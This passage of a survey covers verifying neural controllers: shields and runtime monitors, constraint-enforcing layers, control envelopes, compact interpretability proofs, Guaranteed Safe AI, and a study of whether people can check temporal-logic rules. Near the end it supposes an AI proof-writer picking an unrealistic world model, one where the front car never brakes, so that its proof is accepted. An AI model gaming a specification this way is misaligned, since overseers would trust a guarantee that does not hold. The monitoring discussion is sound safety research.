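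A tree with only three nodes achieved a perfect score at balancing a pole on a cart. A solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten time steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, which means that the system returns to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable. They therefore extracted another tree from a conventional controller that calculates its actions from the equations of motion, and proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree was stable. Explicit knowledge helped here because it gave the tree a property that the learned policy lacked.

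In the other experiments, the contribution of knowledge is less clear. Someone had to decide that the ball's position and velocity were the right inputs, but the tree's thresholds come from the network's behaviour. The fast proofs mainly show the benefit of a simple form with a few meaningful inputs.

The trees lost no performance on these small tasks. On a harder one, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014, about 4 percent below the network's 4,189. That tree had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues report no proof about it. Trees of this size are also hard for people to check. Ringer and Tokic (2026) point out in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that extracted policies often remain too large for people to understand reliably.

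### Longer proofs and larger tasks

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined whether tree policies for the pole and cart stay safe for 200 steps instead of ten. They trained 21 policies with VIPER and 32 with a newer method, then selected three from each group with near-perfect average scores.

The verifier starts with a box that contains every permitted starting state. The tree's thresholds cut this box into pieces, and the tree takes a single action throughout each piece. The verifier then uses the equations of motion to calculate where each piece moves, encloses the result in a new box, and cuts that box at the tree's thresholds again. If a tree has L leaves, one box can become as many as Lⁿ boxes after n steps, or 10 billion boxes for ten leaves and ten steps. The verifier discards boxes that lie inside others, which keeps the real number far lower, but it still often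 runs out of memory.

All six policies passed the ten-step check, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. Some of these results may reflect the verifier's limits, because it overestimates which states the system can reach. But König and colleagues found real failures in two policies. One of the two failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test with 1,000 random runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

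They then retrained tree policies from the states that led to violations. The average number of proven steps rose from 64 to at least 93, while the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. In 40 of 48 runs, the verifier ran out of memory. The method worked much better on a task with only two state variables, where a car must build momentum to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, it produced a policy that provably reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. The same procedure without counterexamples succeeded in 46 runs.

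The simple form of a decision tree doesn't guarantee an easy safety proof. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) shows that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system controlled by a tree is safe, even if the system's dynamics are as simple as possible. If the number of steps is limited, the problem becomes solvable but is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. A computer can check one decision of a tree quickly, but it may have to follow an enormous number of possible sequences of decisions.

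Some developers avoid the repeated cutting by dividing the state space into a fixed number of cells and having the controller treat all states in a cell alike. According to *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), this makes proofs about the controller and its environment much more scalable. Some of these controllers are exactly equivalent to a logic circuit, so engineers can repair a fault by changing a small part of the circuit. But on a regular grid, the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

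Kohler and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, to imitate expert networks on tasks ranging from simple control problems to video games. Some solved Pong, which has 20 state variables, and the running robot task, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. No type of policy was best on every task. A tree offered the best balance of simplicity and performance on Pong, while a small network did so on a spacecraft-landing task.

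Kohler and colleagues measured verification times only for networks because they objected to comparing different tools. These times grew roughly exponentially with network size. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports exponential growth for groups of trees as well, and the models that were fastest to verify were also less robust. None of these studies compares verification times for a tree and an equally capable network on a large task, so the advantage Bastani and colleagues reported in 2018 remains unconfirmed beyond small problems.

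### Programs with a proven safe region

Verma and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, extracted short programs instead of trees. Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperform these programs even on the pole-and-cart task. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to accept a weaker program while keeping the network's performance.

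They begin with a template for the program. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, the template multiplies the angle and the angular velocity by two unknown numbers and adds the results. A search then looks for numbers that make the program imitate the network while avoiding unsafe states. One result was

push = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity.

A solver next searches for an invariant, a region of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can't leave while the program controls it. Finding such a region proves that the system stays safe indefinitely. If the solver can't find one for all starting states, the method finds a program and a region for some of them, then repeats the search for the rest. The final program chooses among these simpler programs according to the current state. When Zhu and colleagues allowed the pendulum to lean by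 at most 23 degrees, the final program needed three simpler ones.

The network was useful even though the finished program doesn't contain it. Zhu and colleagues could not train a safe linear program directly when the strength of each push was tightly limited, but they quickly found one by imitating a network.

### Shields and runtime monitors

Zhu and colleagues run the network and the program together, because a proof about the program doesn't apply to the network it imitates. The program serves as a safety shield, so they don't have to verify the network. At each step, the shield predicts where the network's proposed action would take the system. If the predicted state lies inside the region covered by the proof, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the program chooses the action for that step.

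Suppose a drone has to stay below 120 metres, and its backup program descends by one metre per step. The region below 118 metres is an invariant, because the program never leaves it. If the network outputs a three-metre climb at 117 metres, the shield predicts a height of 120 metres, so it makes the drone descend to 116 instead. The shield would allow a half-metre climb.

Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 control tasks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. On seven of the tasks, the network never failed. The table gives results for six of the other eight. The last two columns show the average number of steps the system took to settle.

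| Task | State variables | Failures of the network alone | Times the shield stepped in | Extra computing time (%) | Steps, network with shield | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 10 | 44 | 59 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 6 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 5 | 146 | 514 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6 | 39 | 55 |
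| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21 | 693 | 1,135 |

The shield prevented every failure. Finding a program and its safe region took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes. The program, which is the only part that engineers can verify, was slower on its own than the shielded network on all 15 tasks, by a factor of up to 3.5. On the oscillator, the shield intervened in about 2 percent of all steps, and about a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary.

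These proofs depend on a correct model of the environment. If a command would take the drone from 117 to 117.5 metres, but an updraught missing from the model lifts it another four metres, it ends up at 121.5 metres. Zhu and colleagues can include disturbances of a limited size, such as the curvature of a road, but engineers have to know how large the disturbances can be. A larger limit also shrinks the region in which the shield doesn't need to override the network.

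A simpler runtime monitor might only check whether a reading or command is within range and switch to a fallback when it isn't. Aircraft designers use similar arrangements. The fallback has to be safe in every situation in which the monitor might trigger it. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot on a pavement, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. Renkhoff and colleagues explain that a shield can also act before the network chooses, by limiting it to safe actions, instead of correcting its choice afterwards.

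The same division of labour can help with networks that are far too large to verify. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) considers networks with millions of neurons that plan a robot's path, whereas proofs that follow such a system through time work only for controllers with hundreds. The method adds a small, verified controller that keeps the robot close to the planned path, and uses this to bound where the robot can go.

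Shields usually enforce safety rather than completion of the task. *BehaVerify* (2026) examines a drone whose behaviour tree, a readable diagram for choosing the next action, relies on a neural network. The verifier proved that the drone would meet its requirement if the network were perfectly accurate. At 99.95 percent accuracy, the proof failed because the network could keep returning an action that made no progress, and the drone would then hover without ever reaching its target. A shield against collisions would not have intervened, because hovering did not cause a collision.

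### Layers that correct the output

If a rule concerns only the current output, developers can build a correction into the network's last layer. The most direct method is projection, which replaces a forbidden output with the nearest allowed one.

Suppose two generators share a line that can carry 150 megawatts, so their outputs must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 150. The network proposes 90 and 70 megawatts, which is 10 too many. The nearest allowed point reduces both by the same amount:

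(90, 70) − (10/2) × (1, 1) = (85, 65).

An output that already respects the limit stays as it is. The limit therefore holds for every demand pattern, without any proof about the network's weights.

A second limit makes the calculation harder. If the second generator must produce at least 68 megawatts, the corrected output of 65 is too low. Raising it to 68 brings the total to 153, which breaks the first limit again. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is (82, 68), and finding it generally requires solving an optimisation problem for every output.

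*HardNet* (Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this search by using a formula that corrects each broken limit without changing the quantities in the others. In the example, it lowers the total by 10 and keeps the second generator at 70, which gives (80, 70). This is slightly further from the network's proposal than (82, 68), but it meets the limits and is quick to calculate. The limits must be linear in the outputs and independent of each other, so there can't be more limits than outputs. Min and colleagues prove that networks that include this formula as a layer can still approximate any continuous function that respects the limits. If the limits' coefficients are fixed, the layer consists only of linear steps and ReLUs, so ordinary verifiers can process it and prove further properties of the corrected output.

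*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) also handles equations and nonlinear limits. Suppose the two generators must together produce exactly 150 megawatts to meet demand. The network predicts only the first output, 90, and a completion step calculates the second as 60. If the second generator can produce at most 55, a correction step shifts some of its load to the first. When each step halves the excess, the outputs become (92.5, 57.5), then (93.75, 56.25). After ten steps, the second generator is still about 0.005 megawatts over its limit. Meeting demand is a hard constraint because the total is exact at every step, but the generator's limit holds only approximately. With nonlinear limits, the steps may not converge to an allowed point.

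Neither layer makes the outputs good. A network that responds badly to demand will produce generator settings that are allowed but expensive. They also can't enforce limits that engineers left out, and if the limits contradict each other for some demand pattern, no output can satisfy them all.

### Monotone networks that can level off

A ReLU network without negative weights is monotone but can't learn a curve that levels off. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2023) solves this by allowing negative weights but limiting how steep the network can be. For the fan controller with ten battery cells, the output is

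g(x) = f(x) + λ(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀),

where f is a network whose output changes by at most λ watts when one cell warms by a degree. Even if f falls as steeply as it can, the added term cancels the fall, so g never decreases. Where the two cancel exactly, g is flat.

Developers guarantee the limit on f by restricting the size of the weights in each layer. The guarantee relies on the product of the layers' limits, which usually overestimates the steepest slope, so the network often has less freedom than λ seems to allow.

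This design also automatically limits sensitivity. If λ is 0.5, warming one cell by a degree raises the fan's power by between 0 and 1 watt. But the guarantee doesn't show that the fan cools the battery well. A controller that always requests 30 watts is monotone and meets both of the fan's power requirements, but it would drain the battery on a cold day and might not cool it enough on a hot one.

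### How often detectors break simple rules

Perception networks rarely have a complete specification, but people can often write rules that connect the networks' outputs. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) does this for videos of road scenes. A detector finds objects in the video and labels what type of object each one is, what it is doing and where it is. There are 41 labels, so each object could receive any of about 2 trillion combinations. *ROAD-R* provides 243 logical requirements that rule out impossible combinations, such as a traffic light that is red and green at once.

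They tested six detectors trained on the videos without these rules. More than 90 percent of the predictions broke at least one rule. Good training data evidently wasn't enough for the detectors to learn even rules that people find obvious.

A correction step can guarantee that the labels are consistent by choosing the closest combination that satisfies all the requirements. Suppose a detector scores a light 0.7 for "red" and 0.6 for "green", and accepts every label above 0.5. The correction drops "green", since that is the smaller change. If the light is green, the corrected output is consistent but wrong. A monitor could have used the contradiction to detect a problem, so engineers should record it before correcting it.

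The rules are therefore also useful for testing. A tester can apply them to millions of unlabelled images and count the violations. This finds only errors that produce an impossible combination, so it doesn't catch cases where a detector misses a pedestrian entirely.

### Networks joined to probabilistic logic

Logical rules can also make a system harder to verify. In a probabilistic neurosymbolic system, a network assigns probabilities to symbols, and a logical component uses them to calculate the probability of an answer. Consider a car that brakes if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. If the network gives these the probabilities p and q, and the system treats them as independent, the probability of braking is

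1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

A robustness proof has to show that the braking probability stays high when the camera image changes slightly. Suppose such changes keep p between 0.8 and 0.9 and q between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest values give a braking probability of 0.82 and the highest give 0.93.

This example is easy because raising either probability always makes braking more likely. With more complicated rules, a symbol may make the answer more likely in some cases and less likely in others. The worst case still lies at the ends of the ranges, but a verifier may have to try up to 2ᵏ combinations of these ends for k symbols. Calculating the answer's probability for one combination can also require adding up exponentially many cases.

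Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, proved that a yes/no version of this calculation is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. For problems in this class, unlike those in NP, checking a proposed solution may require solving a difficult counting problem. Most computer scientists expect NP^PP-complete problems to be harder than verifying an ordinary ReLU network, which is NP-complete.

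Manginas and colleagues therefore settle for approximate bounds. They turn the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications and pass ranges of values through the network and then the circuit, as in ordinary bound propagation. The resulting guarantee is valid but can be loose. For example, the expression

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)

always equals 0.5. If p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the calculation treats p and 1 − p as unrelated, it returns a range from 0.4 to 0.6.

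The method showed its exponential advantage over exact solvers on a standard benchmark that involves adding handwritten digits. Two images allow 100 combinations of digits, and each further image multiplies that number by ten. Manginas and colleagues also used their method to verify a safety property of a driving system that uses large camera images. But the circuit can become exponentially large for some sets of rules, so the method may not scale as well on other tasks as it does on addition.

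These results show that adding logic doesn't always make verification easier. But a purely learned model may not be easier to verify in practice, because it would also have to learn addition or traffic rules, and a verifier would have to handle whatever representation it learned.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Even a system that is provably robust and satisfies all its rules can misinterpret its inputs. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) studies reasoning shortcuts, in which a model gives correct answers using concepts that don't mean what its developers intended.

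Suppose a network reads images of handwritten digits, and a fixed program adds the two numbers it reads. Developers tell the system only the correct sum, not the individual digits. The training data contain two kinds of pairs: a 1 with a 3, labelled 4, and a 1 with a 4, labelled 5. Let a, b and c be the numbers that the network assigns to images of 1, 3 and 4. Training requires

a + b = 4 and a + c = 5.

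The correct solution is a = 1, b = 3 and c = 4, but a = 2, b = 2 and c = 3 also fits, as do three other solutions. A network that has learned the second solution reads every 1 as a 2, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3. Its sums are correct for every pair in the training data. But given a 3 and a 4, it outputs 5 instead of 7, even though the program always adds correctly.

More training on the same kinds of pairs can't remove the shortcut, because the training error is already zero. A robustness proof doesn't expose it either, since the network may classify every slightly altered 1 as a 2. Adding pairs of a 3 and a 4, labelled 7, would leave only the correct solution, as would labelling some images of 1 directly.

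Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the training objective and the design of the network that extracts the concepts. In the example, the rule for addition allows several readings of the digits, and the data contain too few combinations to exclude the wrong readings. They derive remedies for these causes but conclude that shortcuts are difficult to deal with.

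Correct final answers are weak evidence that the concepts behind them are correct. Testers therefore have to compare the concepts directly with labelled examples, especially if another component, such as a shield, will rely on those concepts.

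## Experiments with knowledge given to the verifier

Engineers can also leave a purely learned network unchanged and use explicit knowledge only to check it. The knowledge then can't make the network less accurate, and its contribution is easier to see because engineers can check the same network with and without the knowledge.

### Turning an endless drive into single decisions

Suppose a neural network controls a car's speed behind another car. Every tenth of a second, it receives the gap and how fast the gap is changing, then sets the acceleration. The car must never hit the one in front, however long the trip lasts, but verifiers that follow a system through time can cover only a limited number of steps. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) removed this limit in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* by starting from a control envelope, a rule that defines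 which actions are safe in each state and lets the controller choose among them.

In their model, the front car drives at a constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the rate at which it changes (negative when the cars are getting closer), and B the strongest possible braking. Full braking closes the gap by a further v²/2B before the cars stop approaching each other, so the car stays in control of the situation as long as

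p > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bp.

The envelope always allows full braking. It allows the car to hold its speed for the next T seconds only if full braking would still be enough afterwards:

v² < 2B(p + Tv).

A longer condition covers all other accelerations. The method then has four steps:

1. Engineers prove that a car that stays within the envelope never causes a collision. They use differential dynamic logic, which can describe programs that control continuously changing quantities. The condition on p and v describes an invariant, like the safe regions behind the shields, so it holds after any number of steps.
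2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that determines whether a given action is allowed in a given state.
3. A network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the condition on p and v but in which the network chooses a forbidden action.
4. If no such state exists, the network always stays within the envelope, so the safety proof applies to it too.

The third step no longer involves time, because the verifier checks only one decision in each state. In the study, B is 100 and T is 0.1. If the gap is 5 and the cars approach each other at 25, full braking uses 25²/200 = 3.125 of the gap and avoids a collision. If the network holds its speed for one more interval, the gap shrinks to 2.5, which is less than the 3.125 needed to brake. The verifier reports that decision as a fault without simulating the crash.

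Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but these conditions contain v². Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight lines and splits the problem into cases that an ordinary verifier can handle. Because the lines only approximate the curve, the verifier may report a violation that is not real. Mosaic checks for this by using an exact solver on the surrounding region where no ReLU switches on or off. The network is linear there, so the solver has to deal with only a few inputs instead of every unit.

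### Running times and faults

Teuber and colleagues trained cruise-control networks with 128 and 256 ReLUs. Each complete analysis took 47 to 300 seconds. The larger network chose an unsafe action for about 3 percent of inputs, and simulations that started in the faulty regions ended in crashes. One crash followed an unsafe action close to the state in the example above.

Teuber and colleagues also used the list of faulty regions to repair the network. They trained it further, starting about 13 percent of the practice runs in those regions. After two rounds, the verifier proved in 124 seconds that the network was safe for trips of any length, except when the gap was below 0.08, a case that an emergency brake could handle.

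For comparison, they gave four tools that follow the system through time only 0.009 percent of the states. Only one tool proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car would be safe for a tenth of a second. This difference is much larger than any the power-grid studies found for training penalties. However, the 124 seconds don't include the time needed to prove the envelope safe. Engineers have to do that proof once for each type of system, and can reuse it whenever they retrain the network.

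The envelope made the question finite, but answering it also took a specialised verifier. Teuber and colleagues gave the resulting formula and the same network to six general-purpose solvers, which all ran out of memory, exceeded the 12-hour limit or returned "unknown".

The largest networks checked have 270 ReLUs and advise pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. For cases where the other aircraft flies level, the method proved two of eight networks safe in about 20 minutes each. It found faults in the other six, and listing all the faulty regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In another case study, a network that steered an airship performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because certain unlikely gusts of wind could make it fail.

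### Verifying a landing controller with camera geometry

A control envelope refers to quantities such as height and speed, but some controllers receive only camera images. To connect the two, a verifier needs a model of which image the camera produces in each position. The image generator for the taxiing aircraft in the 2026 verification competition learned this from data, so its images may differ from real ones without anyone noticing. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) instead calculated the images from the laws of perspective.

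The network lands an aircraft using black-and-white images, 16 by 16 pixels, of the runway's two edges. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible images. But the aircraft's position and pitch determine which one the camera produces, so the verifier can search over those few numbers instead of all possible images.

To use an ordinary verifier, Santa Cruz and Shoukry had to write the camera as a ReLU network. Perspective involves dividing by distance, which ReLUs can't do exactly, so they described the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the image. Whether an edge crosses a particular pixel then depends only on sums and comparisons, which ReLUs can represent exactly. The camera network needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each edge, or about 35,000 in total, and its weights all come from geometry rather than training.

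They joined this network to the controller and divided the space of possible states into 4,096 cubes. From the equations of flight, they calculated how much the steering command could vary within a cube without making the approach unsafe. A verifier then checked whether the controller stayed within that limit, which took an average of 76 seconds per cube. At that rate, checking all 4,096 cubes would take about 3.6 days. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network was safe, but they give running times for only a few hundred cubes.

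The requirement was only that the aircraft stay out of one unsafe region, and the analysis covered only 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. The camera model leaves out noise, so it can't represent rain on the lens or worn paint on the runway. Higher resolution also takes a lot of computation, because an image with a million pixels would need 68 million ReLUs for each edge.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extended the idea to flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs and runway markings. Its network estimates the camera's position and orientation relative to the object, with a guaranteed limit on the error. The guarantee holds only if the whole object is visible, its appearance distinguishes one position from another, and the image differs from the ideal one by no more than a fixed number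 of pixels. Allowing more noise raises the limit. Here the geometry also generates the training images, so the network is an informed model as well as one checked with explicit knowledge.

### Proofs based on how a network works

A verifier can also be given knowledge of how the trained network computes its answers, which is what mechanistic interpretability studies. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this knowledge can shorten a proof of the network's performance. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and the networks answered 99.92 percent of them correctly on average.

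Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks do it. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each input receives. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a 50 receives about 41 times as much weight as a 47. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

This understanding makes it possible to skip most inputs. For networks of this type, Gross and colleagues proved that the answer to a sequence is correct if the network correctly answers certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest. The table gives the average accuracy that each method could prove.

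| Method of proof | Operations | Proven accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92 |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Check two numbers at a time | 2.1 million | 34.9 |
| Check two numbers at a time, with averaging | 2.1 million | 70.2 |
| As above, with simplified versions of two parts of the network | 2.1 million | 61.0 |

The second method needs about 4 million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than 5 percentage points. Moving from three numbers to two reduces the operations by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points, even with averaging. This tradeoff is poor for this task but would be better for a larger one. If the networks had to handle a thousand times as many different numbers, the three-number proof would need a billion times as many operations, while the two-number proofs would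 need only about a million times as many.

Averaging helps because a proof that treats two parts of a network separately can give a variable they share a different value in each part. The same problem loosened the approximate bounds for probabilistic logic. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the shared variable's average effect into one part. They knew where to do this because they had seen which inputs barely affect which parts of the network.

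### Why small unexplained errors loosen the bound

The explanation of these networks is very good but not perfect. The main pattern in the attention mechanism is about 620 times stronger than the next one, but a proof still has to account for the remainder. If nobody knows how the leftover errors combine, the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination.

A hundred errors of +1 or −1 with random signs usually add up to around 10 in size, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 100. The problem is worse when errors pass through several layers. If each of 20 layers could double an error, the proof would have to allow for a millionfold increase, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice.

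Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a single-layer network. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest estimating what happens in typical cases instead, but that would not give a worst-case guarantee.

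Better explanations led to tighter bounds, in addition to any gains from a cleverer method of proof. When Gross and colleagues applied the same kind of proof to different networks, the bound was tighter for those whose attention mechanism came closer to a single pattern. For one group of proofs, this closeness accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in the bound.

These proofs are about average accuracy, a weaker requirement than those for the cruise controller. A proof that a network is right at least 95.3 percent of the time doesn't identify the inputs on which it may fail. If any wrong answer could cause an accident, engineers would still have to check for those failures.

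Later work has used compact proofs mainly to judge explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have obtained useful bounds for transformers that perform modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and more general group operations. These tasks are more interesting than finding a maximum but still far simpler than driving a car or writing text.

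The main obstacle to proving things about larger models is that people have to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes using a crosscoder, an additional network trained to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of simpler features. If researchers found a general way to turn a crosscoder into a proof, they could apply it to any model that has a crosscoder. The proof would also have to bound the crosscoder's own errors, so unexplained remainders would still be a problem.

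### Guaranteed safe AI

Seshia and colleagues list three inputs that all formal verification needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Seshia, proposes a similar structure for making advanced AI systems safe. An explicit world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach.

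The cruise controller is a small example. Its world model consists of the equations for the gap and its rate of change, and its specification is that the gap stays above zero.

The main objection to the proposal is that such a proof holds only for the model of the world. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 2 metres apart. The gap isn't changing, so the envelope allows the car behind to hold its speed. If the front car now brakes hard and the car behind brakes equally hard a tenth of a second later, the car behind travels 3 metres further and hits it. The proof is valid, but its world model assumes that the front car never brakes.

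Seshia and colleagues had outlined a reply to this objection in 2017. They proposed that engineers work out which assumptions about the environment are enough to guarantee safety, and that the system monitor those assumptions while it operates. A car could use radar to detect that the car in front is braking. In the example, though, the cars would already be too close for the warning to help. Monitoring works only if the system can still reach safety after an assumption fails. Otherwise, the engineers need a world model that allows for the failure from the start. Here, that means proving a new envelope that requires a larger gap.

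Weaker assumptions make a proof apply to more situations, but they usually force the system to be more cautious. Seshia and colleagues would ideally use the weakest assumptions that still guarantee safety, but they accept that engineers may have to choose stronger ones, because the system must check the assumptions quickly and a human operator may need to understand them.

This reply is more convincing in some environments than in others. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, argues that control engineers already have world models whose errors can be bounded. These models compress the behaviour of a physical system into a few patterns. One of them predicted temperatures in a data centre from about a hundred measurement points, and an error bound determined when the cooling controller could rely on the predictions. As a general test, Ghosh proposes that for every action, a model must either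 predict the result within a guaranteed tolerance or flag that it can't.

Ghosh also notes that engineers had to recalibrate the constants in these older models' error bounds for each installation, and that the guarantees covered only seconds. Learned world models can represent more complicated behaviour over longer periods, but they mostly lack such bounds. Systems that work among people are also harder to model because, as Seshia and colleagues point out, human behaviour is variable and uncertain, and a model learned from behavioural data depends on the quality of the data and the features its designers chose. A guarantee about a cooling system is therefore much more plausible than one about an AI system that gives advice to millions of people.

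### AI systems that write proofs

AI systems that write formal proofs could reduce the human work these methods require. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so engineers don't have to trust the system that wrote it. How much this helps depends on which part of the work takes the most effort.

Control envelopes are good candidates. Their equations are short, but finding an invariant and proving that it works both take skill. Software can already construct some envelopes automatically. A system that could do this for more complicated machines would extend the method of Teuber and colleagues to applications that don't yet have an envelope. The same applies to formulas that convert a bound on a physics-informed network's residual into a bound on its error.

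AI could also help with compact proofs. Each one combines a general theorem written by people with a computer calculation on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues devised 102 such proof strategies for a single task. An AI system could write and test many more, including strategies for larger networks. But if a network's small errors cancel for no simple reason, a short proof may not exist.

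Checking the finished network is already automatic, but it takes computing time. A better proof writer might find a useful way to divide the problem, but it can't remove the exponential worst case or supply the specification that perception tasks lack.

People would still have to read the theorem and its assumptions, even if they never read the proof. An AI system that had to prove the cruise controller safe could choose a world model in which the front car never brakes, and Lean would accept the proof.

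## Experiments on whether people can check explicit rules

A computer can prove that a controller obeys a rule, but a person has to judge whether the rule expresses what its writer meant. Advocates of explicit rules often assume that people can do this because the rules are readable. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this assumption at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Leahy had also co-written the 2022 report that proposed the hypothesis. On average, participants judged fewer than half of the cases correctly.

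### Capture the flag

The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how measured quantities may change over time. Its operator G ("always") requires a condition to hold throughout a period, and F ("finally") requires it to hold at least once. In the game, a blue robot on a grid has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never move. Suppose an engineer writes this rule for the blue robot:

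F[0,30](at the flag) and G[0,30](more than one square from red).

In plain words, the robot reaches the flag at some point in the first 30 steps and stays more than one square away from red the whole time. A robot that carries the flag home can satisfy this rule. But so can a robot that reaches the flag and stays there, which doesn't win. The rule is therefore invalid, because it allows at least one path that fails. To fix it, the engineer could replace the first part with

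F[0,20](at the flag and F[0,10](at home)).

The inner period starts when the robot reaches the flag, so the robot gets home by step 30 at the latest.

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, mostly from a pool of volunteers from the general public. They also invited researchers in formal methods, the field of mathematical specification and proof. After a tutorial and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. Each case paired a starting position with a rule, and participants had to decide whether every permitted path wins, some permitted path loses, or no path can satisfy the rule. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer on top of a $5 payment.

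The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33 percent. But half of the 60 rules were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would score about 50 percent.

### Who approved invalid rules

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but they approved rules that allowed a loss more often than they rejected them. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning path. In the example above, someone could easily picture the robot carrying the flag home and approve the rule. Rejecting a valid rule wastes time, but approving an invalid one is more dangerous because it leaves a fault in the system.

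People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 participants who counted as familiar were very confident, and about equally confident whether their answers were right or wrong, so their confidence would be a poor guide to which rules need rechecking. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on another specification language, Z, in which years of experience predicted accurate interpretation better than type of training did.

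Each rule appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, which researchers also use to make learned policies readable. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Participants still tended to prefer the text, so people's preferences are weak evidence of what helps them find faults. This also limits what we can learn from studies such as *SpecSyn* (2026), in which 17 trained students rated machine-written program specifications about as highly as reference ones but didn't have to find errors in them.

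### Claims of interpretability

Siu and colleagues also checked whether other researchers had evidence for calling temporal logic interpretable. They searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited social science research in support but didn't use it in their methods. None of the 25 had tested whether people other than the authors could interpret the specifications. The search covered only one database, so it may have missed some tests. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a wider review that Siu co-wrote found that researchers test very few explainable AI systems on people.

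One of the simpler formulas that Siu and colleagues quote from this literature allows a motion in either of two cases. In the first, z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and the speed v stays at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490. In the second, z doesn't stay below 1.69 and y drops below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. Each part is clear, but it is hard to picture every motion the whole formula allows.

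Siu told MIT News that formal methods might make systems interpretable in a limited sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation". The paper's claims are more cautious, and it doesn't use its accuracy figures to predict how well people would validate real robots.

### Making reviewers draw examples

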